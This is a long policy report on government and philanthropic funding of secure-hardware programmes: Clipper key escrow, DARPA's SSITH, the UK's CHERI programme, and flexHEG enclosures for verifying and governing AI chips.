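In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. Blaze (2011), who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, recounts the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The government feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, hurriedly designed an alternative. Officials persuaded AT&T to use it, and the company recalled the original model.

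In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. It also used export rules to attract other firms. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so firms needed a special licence to export it, but they could freely export products that contained Clipper.

The system relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. Each Clipper chip had a permanent secret key, called its unit key. The government split its copy of that key into two shares and gave one to each of two agencies. To rebuild the key, an investigator compared the shares bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. Shares of 0110 and 1101, for example, give the key 1011. A single share reveals nothing about the key, so neither agency could unlock a call alone.

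For each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key, which encrypted the conversation. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key and sent it at the start of the call, along with the chip's serial number. Police with a wiretap could record all of this, read the serial number with a key common to all Clipper chips, and ask the two agencies for their shares of the unit key. They could then use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use that to decrypt the conversation.

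The NSA also designed Skipjack, the cipher that scrambled the conversation, and kept it secret until 1998. Clipper's tamper-resistant hardware protected the cipher from anyone who tried to extract it.

### Why Clipper failed

Cryptographers objected almost immediately. Criminals had little reason to use encryption that the government had announced it could decrypt. The database of unit keys would be a tempting target for spies. Buyers had to trust a secret cipher from an intelligence agency. They also had to pay for special hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data in software.

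In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the escrow design as a federal standard, Smid's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). Later that year Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the strong encryption but make the government's copy of the key useless. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not affect users' privacy, and that government researchers had known about it and accepted it. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow. This was a fair defence of the engineering, but it conceded the critics' point that criminals could avoid escrow by using other devices.

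AT&T was the only company that made a full product based on the Clipper chip. The government's order paid for that product but did not create a market, because private buyers could get encryption elsewhere without built-in wiretap access.

Clipper suffered from its purpose, its secrecy and its engineering, but its purpose did the most damage. Even if the government had published Skipjack and repaired the flaw, buyers would still have had to pay extra for a feature that served the police. Blaze also thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with sounder engineering. The flaw is unlikely to have put off many buyers, since it harmed the wiretapper and not the user. Secrecy did more harm than the flaw, because it made people rely on the NSA's word when they had most reason to doubt its motives.

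The benefit to the public also looks small in hindsight. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when American investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted data from a computer at one end of the conversation. Messaging apps with strong encryption became popular later, so encryption may since have become a bigger problem for the police. But in 1993 the government appears to have overestimated what Clipper would achieve, at least over the next two decades.

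The export reward did not last either, because by the end of the 1990s the government let firms export mass-market products with strong encryption. A firm that had accepted key escrow to win foreign sales would then have lost its advantage over firms that had waited. Chip makers could fear the same outcome if they invest in tamper resistance to earn an easier export licence.

Companies that disliked Clipper could encrypt their data with software on a computer for almost nothing, but software can't replace an AI chip, so buyers who dislike location checks still need GPUs. A government therefore has a better chance of getting buyers to accept a governance feature in an AI chip than it had with Clipper, as long as no rival offers a similar chip without one.

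### What SSITH tried to block

DARPA started SSITH with its own version of the underinvestment argument. Salmon (2017), in *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH)*, told potential contractors that chip firms secured only what they could "monetize". He estimated that the secure areas in Arm and Intel processors covered about 10% of a processor's capability and left the rest unprotected. His estimate was rough, and the presentation was meant to attract proposals, but his argument fits the history of confidential computing, which Nvidia built because customers would pay for it.

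SSITH was meant to stop attacks in which software exploits a weakness in hardware. Salmon counted 6,488 vulnerabilities recorded in 2015, 43% of which allowed such attacks. He projected that SSITH would have prevented 31% of the total, or about 2,000. Software makers usually fix such flaws one at a time, but DARPA wanted processors that would block seven whole classes of them, including flaws nobody had yet discovered.

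One of these classes is the buffer error, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved and overwrites something else. An attacker can use this to take control. Another class involves permissions. In one of Salmon's examples, attackers used malicious firmware to set a storage device's encryption keys. A processor could prevent this by tagging both the memory that holds the keys and the instructions allowed to use it, and refusing access unless both tags are present.

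DARPA's *SSITH Technology* describes several approaches that the research teams tried. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin added circuits that run alongside the main processor and check its instructions for signs of an attack. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a processor with stronger enclaves, a type of TEE. The University of Michigan's Morpheus encrypts the addresses that programs use to find data, and keeps changing the encryption so that whatever an attacker learns soon becomes useless. The research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge worked on CHERI, which limits the memory that each part of a program can reach. DARPA had funded CHERI since 2010.

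The programme cost little by the standards of the chip industry. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $18.4 million for the 2018 financial year, $22.8 million budgeted for 2019 and $19.0 million requested for 2020. The total is about $60 million, roughly the price of 2,000 H100s.

The individual contracts were small too. Keller (2018), in *DARPA chooses five to develop design tools for cybersecurity and trusted computing*, reports maximum values of $11.5 million for Lockheed Martin, $9.8 million for the non-profit Draper Laboratory, $7.6 million for SRI, $2.9 million for Cornell University and $1.1 million for the University of California, San Diego. Michigan could receive about $3.6 million over three phases, according to SAM Daily's award notice, *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and firmware (SSITH)* (2017).

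DARPA gave the teams three processor designs to modify. All three used RISC-V, an open set of basic processor instructions that anyone can build on without paying for a licence. The shared designs made the results easier to compare, and outsiders could study them without a chip firm's permission. The smallest design had about 300,000 transistors and the largest about 25 million. An H100 has about 80 billion, so a method that worked in SSITH would still need a lot of engineering before it could protect an AI chip.

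DARPA also set the teams targets of less than a 10% loss in performance, no increase in power use, and less than a 30% increase in chip area. Salmon illustrated the difficulty of the area target with a simulation by the defence company BAE Systems, in which tagging reduced performance by less than 10% but roughly doubled the area. Chip firms would be reluctant to accept that increase, since they could use the same area to make the processor faster.

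### What the bug bounty found

From July to October 2020, DARPA let outsiders attack the designs in its first bug bounty. It worked with the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service and Synack, a company with a community of security researchers. The teams loaded their designs onto reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud, and the researchers attacked them remotely.

DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours attacking more than 980 of these emulated processors. They found ten confirmed flaws, seven critical and three of high severity. The teams fixed four during the contest, and the researchers checked the repairs.

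DARPA supplied programs with deliberate weaknesses for the hardware to protect, and also invited researchers to write their own programs to disprove the teams' security claims. Most of the reports came from the researchers' own programs. This is a good reason to use outside testers, because a developer who chooses all the tests may miss important cases.

Most of the critical flaws involved interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. HEMs could have the same problem. For example, Petrie's firmware version of offline licensing would need the chip's firmware and secure memory to work together correctly, even if each was sound on its own.

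The University of Michigan team reported that none of the 525 researchers who tested Morpheus broke into it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA funded project demonstrates security of puzzle protected computer processor*. This is encouraging, but it comes from one contest that lasted a few months. The results also don't include a comparison with ordinary processors, so they can't show how much protection any of the designs added.

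The contest did not cover physical attacks. Researchers only had access to the chips through the cloud, so they could not open one or probe its wiring. DARPA had excluded such attacks from the whole programme, along with tamper-resistant packaging and secrets that leak through a chip's electromagnetic signals. SSITH therefore did little research on the problem that matters most for governance features, an owner who attacks the chip in a laboratory.

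### Where the designs went

In his plan, Salmon recognised that DARPA would have to convince firms that better security was in their interest. He wanted security measurements that would show its value to customers, and design tools that would make it cheap to add. By April 2017 DARPA was already trying to recruit Intel, Texas Instruments, the chip maker NXP and the medical device company Medtronic, among others. But the plan did not include a mandate or a promise to buy chips.

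Little has been published about what followed. In October 2021, Lockheed Martin expected to spend two years putting its design on a chip with two Arm processor cores (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *SSITH*, a summary of the completed programme, reports that commercial designs have incorporated the technologies but names no firms. This is weak evidence of adoption, because a firm could have used one small part or tried a design without selling it.

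CHERI has the clearest record. Watson (2024) lists a prototype processor from Arm, an open design from Microsoft, a development board from lowRISC and commercial processor designs from Codasip. However, SSITH deserves only part of the credit. SRI's *The new CHERI-enabled Morello boards* names two other DARPA programmes that supported the work, and Arm had joined it in 2014, three years before SSITH began. DARPA sponsored more CHERI work under a later contract called ETC, according to the project's website, CTSRD-CHERI.

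The programme also produced useful testing tools. The software company Galois had built the platform for the bug bounty, and DARPA released the platform and tools as open source in June 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Other researchers can use them to test new processors before anyone pays to manufacture a chip.

| | Clipper | SSITH |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Secret cipher and classified escrow details | Open base designs, with some applications possibly classified |
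| Who benefits | Users get encryption, police get access | The chip's owner and user |
| Independent testing | Blaze's tests, after the launch | More than 580 researchers, before any chips went on sale |
| Route to products | Government orders and easier exports | Voluntary adoption, with tools to reduce the cost |

The two programmes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. SSITH was more open than Clipper, but it also did not require buyers to accept a feature that served someone else. Some separate evidence suggests that secrecy limits adoption. Salmon noted that most of the Pentagon's other efforts to build secure processors were classified, and that such projects tended to serve one application and were hard to use elsewhere.

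SSITH's approach to getting its work into products would also be a poor fit for governance features. Measurements and cheap design tools can lead a firm to add a feature its customers want. They do little to encourage firms to adopt offline licensing, because some customers would dislike an off-switch even more if it were proven to work well.

### Fear of backdoors

Distrust of government chips has long outlasted Clipper. When Nvidia compared location checks to Clipper in August 2025, it was answering a Chinese regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips might have backdoors. The same objection could apply to any chip feature a government pays for, because buyers may assume the feature gives that government secret access, whatever its stated purpose.

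Supporters of location checks point out that similar functions are common. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives their example of the iPhone, which has location functions and can be disabled remotely if stolen. The iPhone's functions help its owner recover or protect the phone, while a location check on an exported GPU helps the US government watch the owner, which weakens the comparison.

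A better reply is that a timing check reveals only a chip's identity and rough distance. Open designs and outside testing would let a suspicious buyer partly confirm this. If the design is public, the buyer's own engineers can look for hidden functions, and so can universities in countries that distrust the United States. A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to look hard. Arm and Microsoft both built on CHERI work that the Pentagon had paid for, so military funding alone does not scare off every firm. But CHERI protects the chip's user, and neither company had much reason to suspect DARPA of spying on it. A Chinese or Malaysian buyer might be more suspicious of a location check.

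Openness also has to cover the whole design. Salmon planned to keep the main methods and at least one example unclassified, while some applications and specialised components could be secret. In June 2021, van Bergen filed a public records request for the source code of Michigan's design (van Bergen, 2021, *Morpheus (SSITH)*), which suggests that the code was not easy to obtain. If a governance programme published its general method but kept the finished circuits secret, buyers could not check the part that worried them most.

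Even if a design is fully public, the chip in a buyer's data centre may not match it. Someone could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, during design or manufacture. SSITH excluded this threat, so its bug bounty provides no evidence about it. Inspectors could buy chips at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. If the maker had altered 1% of a large shipment, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, and the inspectors would still have to find the change among the tens of billions of transistors on a chip.

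Firmware updates create a similar problem. A chip may match its published design on the day of delivery, but whoever holds the signing key can later install firmware that does something else. Caliptra's second signature reduces this risk by letting the owner refuse an update. A regulator might not want owners to have that power, since they could also refuse a fix for a broken location check.

Openness helps least when buyers object to a power that the government openly claims. The government had announced Clipper's backdoor, so critics did not have to search for it. Similarly, publishing every detail of an offline licensing scheme would only confirm that whoever signs the licences can shut down the chips. Clipper's designers tried to limit the government's power by splitting each key between two agencies. Both agencies belonged to the US government, so this did little to reassure foreigners.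 Two countries could instead each hold a share of the key that signs licences. Neither could then issue a licence alone, but either could shut down the other's chips by withholding its share.

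## The UK's Digital Security by Design programme

The UK government's Digital Security by Design programme, which ran from 2019 to 2025, was the largest test of CHERI, the memory protection technology that DARPA had funded since 2010. The government put in £70 million and justified the spending with a market failure argument much like the one for AI chips. The programme's main product, a full-scale prototype processor from Arm, worked as intended. Persuading companies to put CHERI in their own products was harder, and the government was still funding that effort in late 2026.

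### How CHERI works

Programs find their data with pointers, which are numbers that give locations in memory. An ordinary processor doesn't check whether a pointer leads to data the program is supposed to use. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains the location, bounds on the memory the program may reach with it, and permissions, such as whether the program may write there or only read. ETN's *CHERI voi olla tärkein tietoturvahanke vuosikymmeniin* explains that the processor blocks any access that breaks these limits. The hardware also protects the capability, so a program can't edit it to get around them.

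Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes for a user's name, at locations 1000 to 1015, and location 1016 records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker types a name with 17 characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, an ordinary processor writes the last character to location 1016, which could make the attacker an administrator. On a CHERI processor, the pointer to the name has bounds of 1000 and 1015. The processor compares 1016 with those bounds and stops the program before it writes there.

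CHERI can also divide software into compartments, each with access only to the memory it needs. An attacker who takes over one compartment then can't easily reach the others. Compartmentalisation is less mature than the bounds checks, according to *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Memory errors account for about 70% of software vulnerabilities, according to research from Google and Microsoft cited in DSIT's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025). *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*, an announcement by the state research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), stretches this figure by saying that CHERI blocks up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks. The proportion of attacks blocked could be quite different, because attackers use some flaws much more than others and often just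 steal a password. A mid-term report from UKRI (2025) makes a more careful claim, citing theoretical studies in which CHERI could have prevented around two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that had led to security patches.

Supporters also suggest that CHERI could have limited or prevented the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed computers and caused an estimated $5.4 billion in losses. However, CHERI's bounds checks would also have stopped the faulty program. Keeping the rest of the computer running would have required CHERI's compartments, which are less mature.

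### Why the government paid

UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025) sets out the official case for the programme, which rested partly on the standoff described earlier, in which hardware and software makers each wait for the other. The case also rested on a lack of demand, since most customers did not know about the risk and so were not asking for safer chips. Companies therefore kept patching flaws one at a time, and none had a commercial reason to fix the underlying problem alone.

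The standoff was a good reason to pay for a prototype, because programmers can't adapt their software to a chip they don't have. But a prototype does much less to address a lack of demand. The official reasoning also left out the possibility that companies might understand CHERI well and still prefer to use the space on their chips for something else.

### From Cambridge to the Morello board

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI had been working on CHERI for almost a decade when the government announced the programme in January 2019. Arm had been working with them since 2014 but had not made a CHERI chip. The Cambridge group wrote on its blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that the programme was an "incredible opportunity" to test CHERI in hardware of industrial scale and quality.

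More than half of the planned £70 million went to that one piece of hardware.

| Work | Public funding |
|---|---|
| Morello prototype, led by Arm with the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh | £37.5m |
| Six trials of CHERI in business settings, such as online retail and cars | £11.8m |
| Nine academic research projects | £9.6m |
| Software for CHERI | £8.2m |
| Social science research on adoption | £3.6m |
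| Boards and support for businesses that wanted to try CHERI | £1.8m |

Arm released the Morello board in January 2022. Its processor was powerful enough for phones, laptops and servers, but Arm built it for research rather than for sale. The pandemic had delayed the programme by nine months, and part shortages later threatened to leave the projects with too few boards.

Fifty-one businesses tried CHERI boards through the programme. The first users struggled, partly because the software and its documentation kept changing. The CHERI Alliance, the technology's trade association, concedes that participants' stability problems were "unsurprising" in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, its reply to a British defence laboratory. The first group of users rated the ease of working with CHERI on Morello at 6.9 out of 10, and the third group rated it at 8.2.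 The third group had only four companies, and the organisers had chosen them more strictly, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

When teams in the projects moved existing software to CHERI, they had to change less than 0.1% of the code. Many programs therefore did not need the extensive rewriting that had seemed necessary to end the standoff between hardware and software makers.

### What the evaluators could measure

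UKRI hired the consultancy RSM UK in 2020 to evaluate the programme, and RSM delivered its final report in July 2025. RSM first set out how the government expected grants to lead to prototypes, and prototypes to products. It then used project records, surveys and interviews to assess how far the programme had got.

RSM's evaluation had no comparison group. RSM agreed with UKRI that there were too few projects for a statistical comparison and that rejected applicants were unlikely to do similar work. It also accepted the view, from its early interviews, that the industry would not have produced such secure hardware by itself, but a comparison would have tested that view. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of what the programme produced but weak evidence that firms had underinvested.

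Another limit is that 21 of the 25 people RSM interviewed for the final report had received awards from the programme. They knew the work well, but many also hoped for more funding. RSM had also carried out the government's 2024 study, *CHERI Adoption and Diffusion Research*, so the two main sources on CHERI's prospects are not independent.

The programme beat several of its targets. It supported 54 master's degrees and doctorates, against a target of 30, and its projects produced 209 publications. UKRI counted 405 new jobs, four times the target. RSM valued those jobs at £29.6 million of economic output, but acknowledged that some of the workers might otherwise have worked elsewhere. This caveat is a version of Goolsbee's objection that research funding partly moves engineers from one project to another.

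Results closer to the market were weaker. The government had wanted 200 companies to evaluate the board favourably, but fewer than 200 businesses took part. UKRI's evaluation reports that 80% of survey respondents rated the board positively for use in future products, but there were only 14 respondents, six of them businesses. The projects wrote 31 pieces of software but had commercialised none. In July 2025 no finished product containing CHERI was on sale, so the programme had not yet prevented any cyberattacks.

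### How much firms would have spent anyway

The evaluation found that companies invested just over £238 million, about twice the £117 million target. UKRI also expects four or five companies to spend another £190 million to bring CHERI to market. That would bring the total to about £429 million, a little over half of the government's goal of £800 million by 2027.

How strongly the £238 million supports the case for public funding depends mainly on how much of it the programme caused. UKRI divides the money into three types, and that share probably differs between them.

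| Type of private money | Amount | Main use | Did the programme cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanying | £102m | Arm's work on Morello | Probably most of it |
| Aligned | £132m | CHERI work outside the funded projects, at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Unclear |
| Pledged | £4.4m | Companies' own share of funded projects | Probably most of it |

Arm's behaviour suggests that public money mattered. Arm had known about CHERI for five years without building a chip, then spent roughly £100 million once the government shared the cost. People interviewed for the evaluation said that Arm later postponed CHERI in its product plans. A company that expected large profits from CHERI would probably not have waited for a grant or postponed the technology afterwards. Without the grant, Arm might still have made a smaller test chip with its own money.

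The aligned money is harder to judge. UKRI defines it as money for research related to the programme's subject that the programme prompted. But the evaluation doesn't show that the programme prompted this research, and some of the examples suggest it didn't. Microsoft was involved in the programme when it developed a version of CHERI for small chips, but it did so without programme money. Codasip, which designs processors, added CHERI to one of its designs in 2023 because a customer wanted it. Both companies might have done the same work using only the research that DARPA had funded.

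The figure is also uncertain. It includes up to £2.8 million of staff time at organisations that received Morello boards, an amount UKRI estimated from typical software salaries. UKRI also counted some money as private without knowing whether it all came from companies. But several companies did not disclose their large investments, so the true total could be higher.

Other public bodies, mainly DSIT and the defence laboratory DSTL, added £30 million to UKRI's £70 million, bringing the total public cost to about £100 million. Each public pound therefore brought in roughly £2.38 if the programme caused all of the private spending, but only £1.06 if it caused none of the aligned spending. The evaluation treats the extra £30 million as a success because the target was only £6 million. Those contributions show that other departments had confidence in CHERI, but taxpayers funded them too.

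### Why phone makers did not adopt CHERI

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in one of its standard designs. Phone makers would then build chips from that design, and at least one major operating system would support it. CHERI could have reached a huge market this way, because Arm's architecture dominates phones. In July 2025 the evaluators judged that route unlikely in the medium term.

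The 2024 study had already explained why. Phone chips are full of features and carefully tuned to save power, and each new generation is slow and expensive to design. CHERI would have to compete for space on the chip with features customers want more. The companies that control the main operating systems would also have to update a large body of existing software, and DSIT concluded that these companies had relatively little incentive to push for a security feature.

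Software needs very few changes to use CHERI, but changing even 0.1% of a large system is a lot of work. In a hypothetical operating system with 100 million lines of code, programmers would have to change up to 100,000 lines, test the whole system again, and support older phones without CHERI. Independent app developers would have work to do too. The projects had shown that the change was possible, but the phone industry still had no good reason to pay for it.

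The study reports that Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft all knew about CHERI, although its supporters had reached engineers better than senior managers. The larger problem, which the government's original reasoning left out, was that customers were unlikely to pay more for CHERI, so companies that knew what it could do chose other features. UKRI's evaluation cites survey evidence that many consumers worry about cyber security but only a few would pay extra for it.

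Arm told the evaluators that it remained interested in CHERI and was designing its own method of dividing software into compartments to be compatible with CHERI's. That could make later adoption cheaper, but it doesn't commit Arm to selling a CHERI processor.

### A smaller market opens

The more promising route came from work the programme had not planned. In September 2022, Microsoft announced that it had adapted CHERI to microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in products such as industrial controls, sensors and medical devices. The design, CHERIoT, uses RISC-V, the open instruction set that DARPA's SSITH programme also used. Microsoft later released the design as open source.

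Microcontrollers avoid many of the problems that kept CHERI out of phones. They are simpler and cheaper to design, and new products often have little existing software to update. Makers of industrial equipment may also have to support a device for many years, so a chip that needs fewer patches can save them money. The adoption study predicted that these devices would adopt CHERI first and that cars, telecoms equipment and defence would take longer.

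From September 2023, the programme paid lowRISC, the engineering company behind OpenTitan, to develop test boards based on Microsoft's design. One of them, Sonata, costs about £340, whereas Morello's high cost had limited how many people could use it. The last group of businesses in the trial scheme worked with Sonata, and all had ideas for continuing afterwards.

This flexibility did more for adoption than the original plan. But it also makes it harder to credit the programme with the success, because the approach that worked began at a large company that did not need a grant. The government helped by making the design easier for smaller companies to use. Three of them, Codasip, SCI Semiconductor and Secqai, announced CHERI processors for 2025.

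### Paying for the first customers

SCI, based in Sheffield, did not have its chip, ICENI, ready to sell when the evaluation came out. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September 2026 SCI had made its first devices and had orders worth over £2 million. Its chief executive, Haydn Povey, called demand "overwhelming", but the orders are small for a chip company. SCI had also won £7.7 million in government contracts. Much of that money funds development, so it is not directly comparable with the orders, but SCI still depends on the state.

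Other companies are also committing to CHERI. Codasip agreed to sell its business in simpler RISC-V processors to concentrate on security (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). In July 2026, lowRISC's partners announced that the next version of OpenTitan's security chip would support CHERI. The support is optional, so customers with certified software can buy the new chip without changing that software (OpenTitan, 2026). This avoids the standoff between hardware and software makers, although some customers may never turn the feature on.

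Some of the new interest comes from concern about AI. OpenTitan's partners justify the change partly by the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws, more than half of which involve memory errors. Tech.eu mentions similar fears about Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI makes memory errors easier to exploit, companies have more to gain from hardware that blocks them. That would increase demand for CHERI without any action by the British government.

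Government policy has shifted from building CHERI to finding users for it. In April 2025, DSIT advertised a contract worth £800,000 before tax for a "managed deployment" project. *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (DSIT, 2025), the contract notice, describes the technology as commercially viable but reports "a pattern of underinvestment" by private firms. Firms normally invest in commercially viable technology, so CHERI probably still offered most of them too little profit, or they were waiting for others to invest first.

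PA Consulting, which won the work, studied seven sectors, identified 25 high-risk systems and drew up detailed plans for four projects in defence and energy. One would protect a device that isolates the displays of high-security computers. Another would put CHERI in the controllers that adjust electricity use to match supply. The projects were due to start in April 2026, in a phase that runs to March 2030. The goal is technology readiness level (TRL) 8, one level below technology proven in everyday use.

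PA's early experience fits the economic argument well. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) reports that suppliers invest more readily when several buyers show interest together, and that companies move fastest when they have a date to work towards, such as a planned equipment replacement or a new regulation. These are PA's impressions of a programme it runs, formed before the four projects began, so they are not yet evidence that the approach works.

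The government has also kept funding products and tools. In November 2025 it announced about £21 million in new awards. Almost £15 million went to chip projects at SCI, lowRISC and the chip company EnSilica, and £6.1 million went to five projects on software and tools. One contract pays the software company Wind River to adapt VxWorks, its operating system for safety-critical equipment, to CHERI on RISC-V. *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026) describes the work.

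In July 2026 UKRI (2026) invited universities to set up a centre for CHERI adoption, which would run from January 2027 to March 2030. It would cost up to £7.7 million, with the public paying 80%. The funding call excludes every other approach to memory safety. That concentrates the effort, but the government risks backing the wrong technology. Software makers can avoid many memory errors by writing in a safer programming language such as Rust, and customers may find that good enough.

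Many of the people RSM interviewed wanted a different kind of help, through regulation, standards or policy. In the final round, they mentioned such government influence more than any other outside factor. They doubted that the government could require CHERI by name, but thought it could set a standard for memory safety that CHERI would meet. One participant argued that procurement and policy would do more than additional funding alone. A memory-safety standard would create demand while leaving companies free to choose Rust or something better.

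### What carries over to AI chips

CHERI is a protective feature that helps a chip's owner keep out attackers who exploit software bugs. It can't report a chip's location or count its calculations, and it won't stop an owner with laboratory equipment from extracting a private key. Morello was a general-purpose processor, and the products now reaching customers are microcontrollers, so the programme provides no direct evidence about GPUs.

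CHERI could still help governance features indirectly. A GPU contains small processors that run its security firmware. If the firmware that checks an offline licence had a memory error, the owner might exploit it to skip the check without opening the chip. CHERI would block many such attacks. It is most likely to reach data centres through OpenTitan, and lowRISC is using its new public funding to prepare a larger CHERI processor for such security platforms.

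The standoff between hardware and software makers should be easier to resolve for AI chips than for phones, because Arm depends on other companies to make phones and write their operating systems, while Nvidia needs fewer partners. But Nvidia, like Arm, would have to choose how to use the limited space on its chips.

Demand is likely to be a bigger obstacle. CHERI offers buyers fewer break-ins and less patching, but after about £100 million of public money it still had no finished product on the market. Most governance features offer buyers much less, and some buyers would pay to avoid them. Britain also did not start looking for first customers until 2025, three years after Morello came out. A government that funded a tamper-resistant enclosure for AI chips and looked for customers only afterwards could end up with a working prototype and no firm willing to use it.

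## FlexHEG and the philanthropic funding of chip governance research

Private donors have already paid for early work on tamper-resistant enclosures for AI chips. These enclosures are part of a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which the researcher David Dalrymple first proposed. Each sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip and a small trusted processor. The processor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders, or stop the chip from breaking a rule. Governments could later change the rule without replacing the hardware.

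The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, then commissioned a three-part study, so public money also helped pay for the design. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), argues that the design would be most distinctive in international agreements, where rival governments may not trust any human inspector with their AI secrets.

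### How a flexHEG chip would work

Petrie and Aarne (2025) call the trusted part the guarantee processor in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Ideally it would have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, which has 192 main computing units, so that it could repeat the work of one unit as a check.

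The interlock is a component that all data and instructions pass through on their way in or out of the AI chip. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Because the interlock works from outside the chip, its designers need to know little about the chip's internal design. Petrie and Aarne think the best place for it is the network interface controller (NIC), the part that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Data centres can swap one maker's NIC for another's, and Amazon already uses its own.

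The enclosure contains a fine mesh of conductors. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. The device can then erase its keys and, if the rules require it, destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage or a tiny charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A battery keeps the sensors running while the chip is unplugged. If inspectors only want to know how an owner has used a chip, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, and it needs neither the battery nor the charge.

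New rules would arrive as updates, which the guarantee processor would accept only if enough of the agreed parties had signed them, for example three governments out of five. This is better than splitting a key between two countries, because no single government could impose a rule or block one. Three of the five could still impose a rule on the other two. Owners might refuse to install a stricter rule, so enforcement would need renewable licences that specify the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months.

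Dalrymple's original plan went further. Chips would enforce the rules entirely on their own, report nothing to anyone, and permanently reject any update that would add surveillance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025), which Dalrymple co-authored, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. A permanent ban on surveillance updates would also depend on firmware that nobody could repair if it had a bug.

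### Proving the size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, without revealing the model. It first switches every chip off and on to clear the memory. Each interlock then generates a new identity number and starts counting its chip's operations from zero. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log of every chip that contributed to the data, with an operation count for each. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log, and where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

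The separate entries prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000, it gets the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes chips usually exchange during training.

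At the end, the guarantee processors add up the entries and sign a certificate that the total is below the limit. The certificate can leave out the exact total, the training data and the model's design.

A developer could try to cheat by passing off the results of an earlier training run as ordinary data. The interlock therefore records a fingerprint of all outside data. An auditor could confirm that they had inspected the data with that fingerprint, or the rules could allow only data at least three months old. Under the three-month rule, a developer trying to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need ten runs of 10<sup>26</sup>, and the waits between them would add up to more than two years.

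The hardest part is getting a reliable count from each chip. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get one from performance counters, power use or the commands sent to the chip. For a stronger check, the developer would declare each operation and the guarantee processor would repeat a random sample. If it repeated one operation in 192, an owner who falsified 600 would have about a 96% chance of being caught. But the guarantee processor has to read the chip's memory to do this, and a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings as they pass through other components. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading that memory, so a feature that customers pay for would interfere with verification.

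### The unsolved engineering

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that much work remains. A Blackwell B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure that fits between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that also surrounds the cooler has to let air or liquid through, and an attacker could use the same openings. They suggest filling the openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or sealing a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and passing its heat through the wall.

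Repairs are difficult because the enclosure is meant to stay sealed. Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. An enclosure with eight GPUs then has a 34% chance of at least one failure, and one with 72 has a 98% chance. Spare GPUs inside the enclosure would help, but they would add to its cost.

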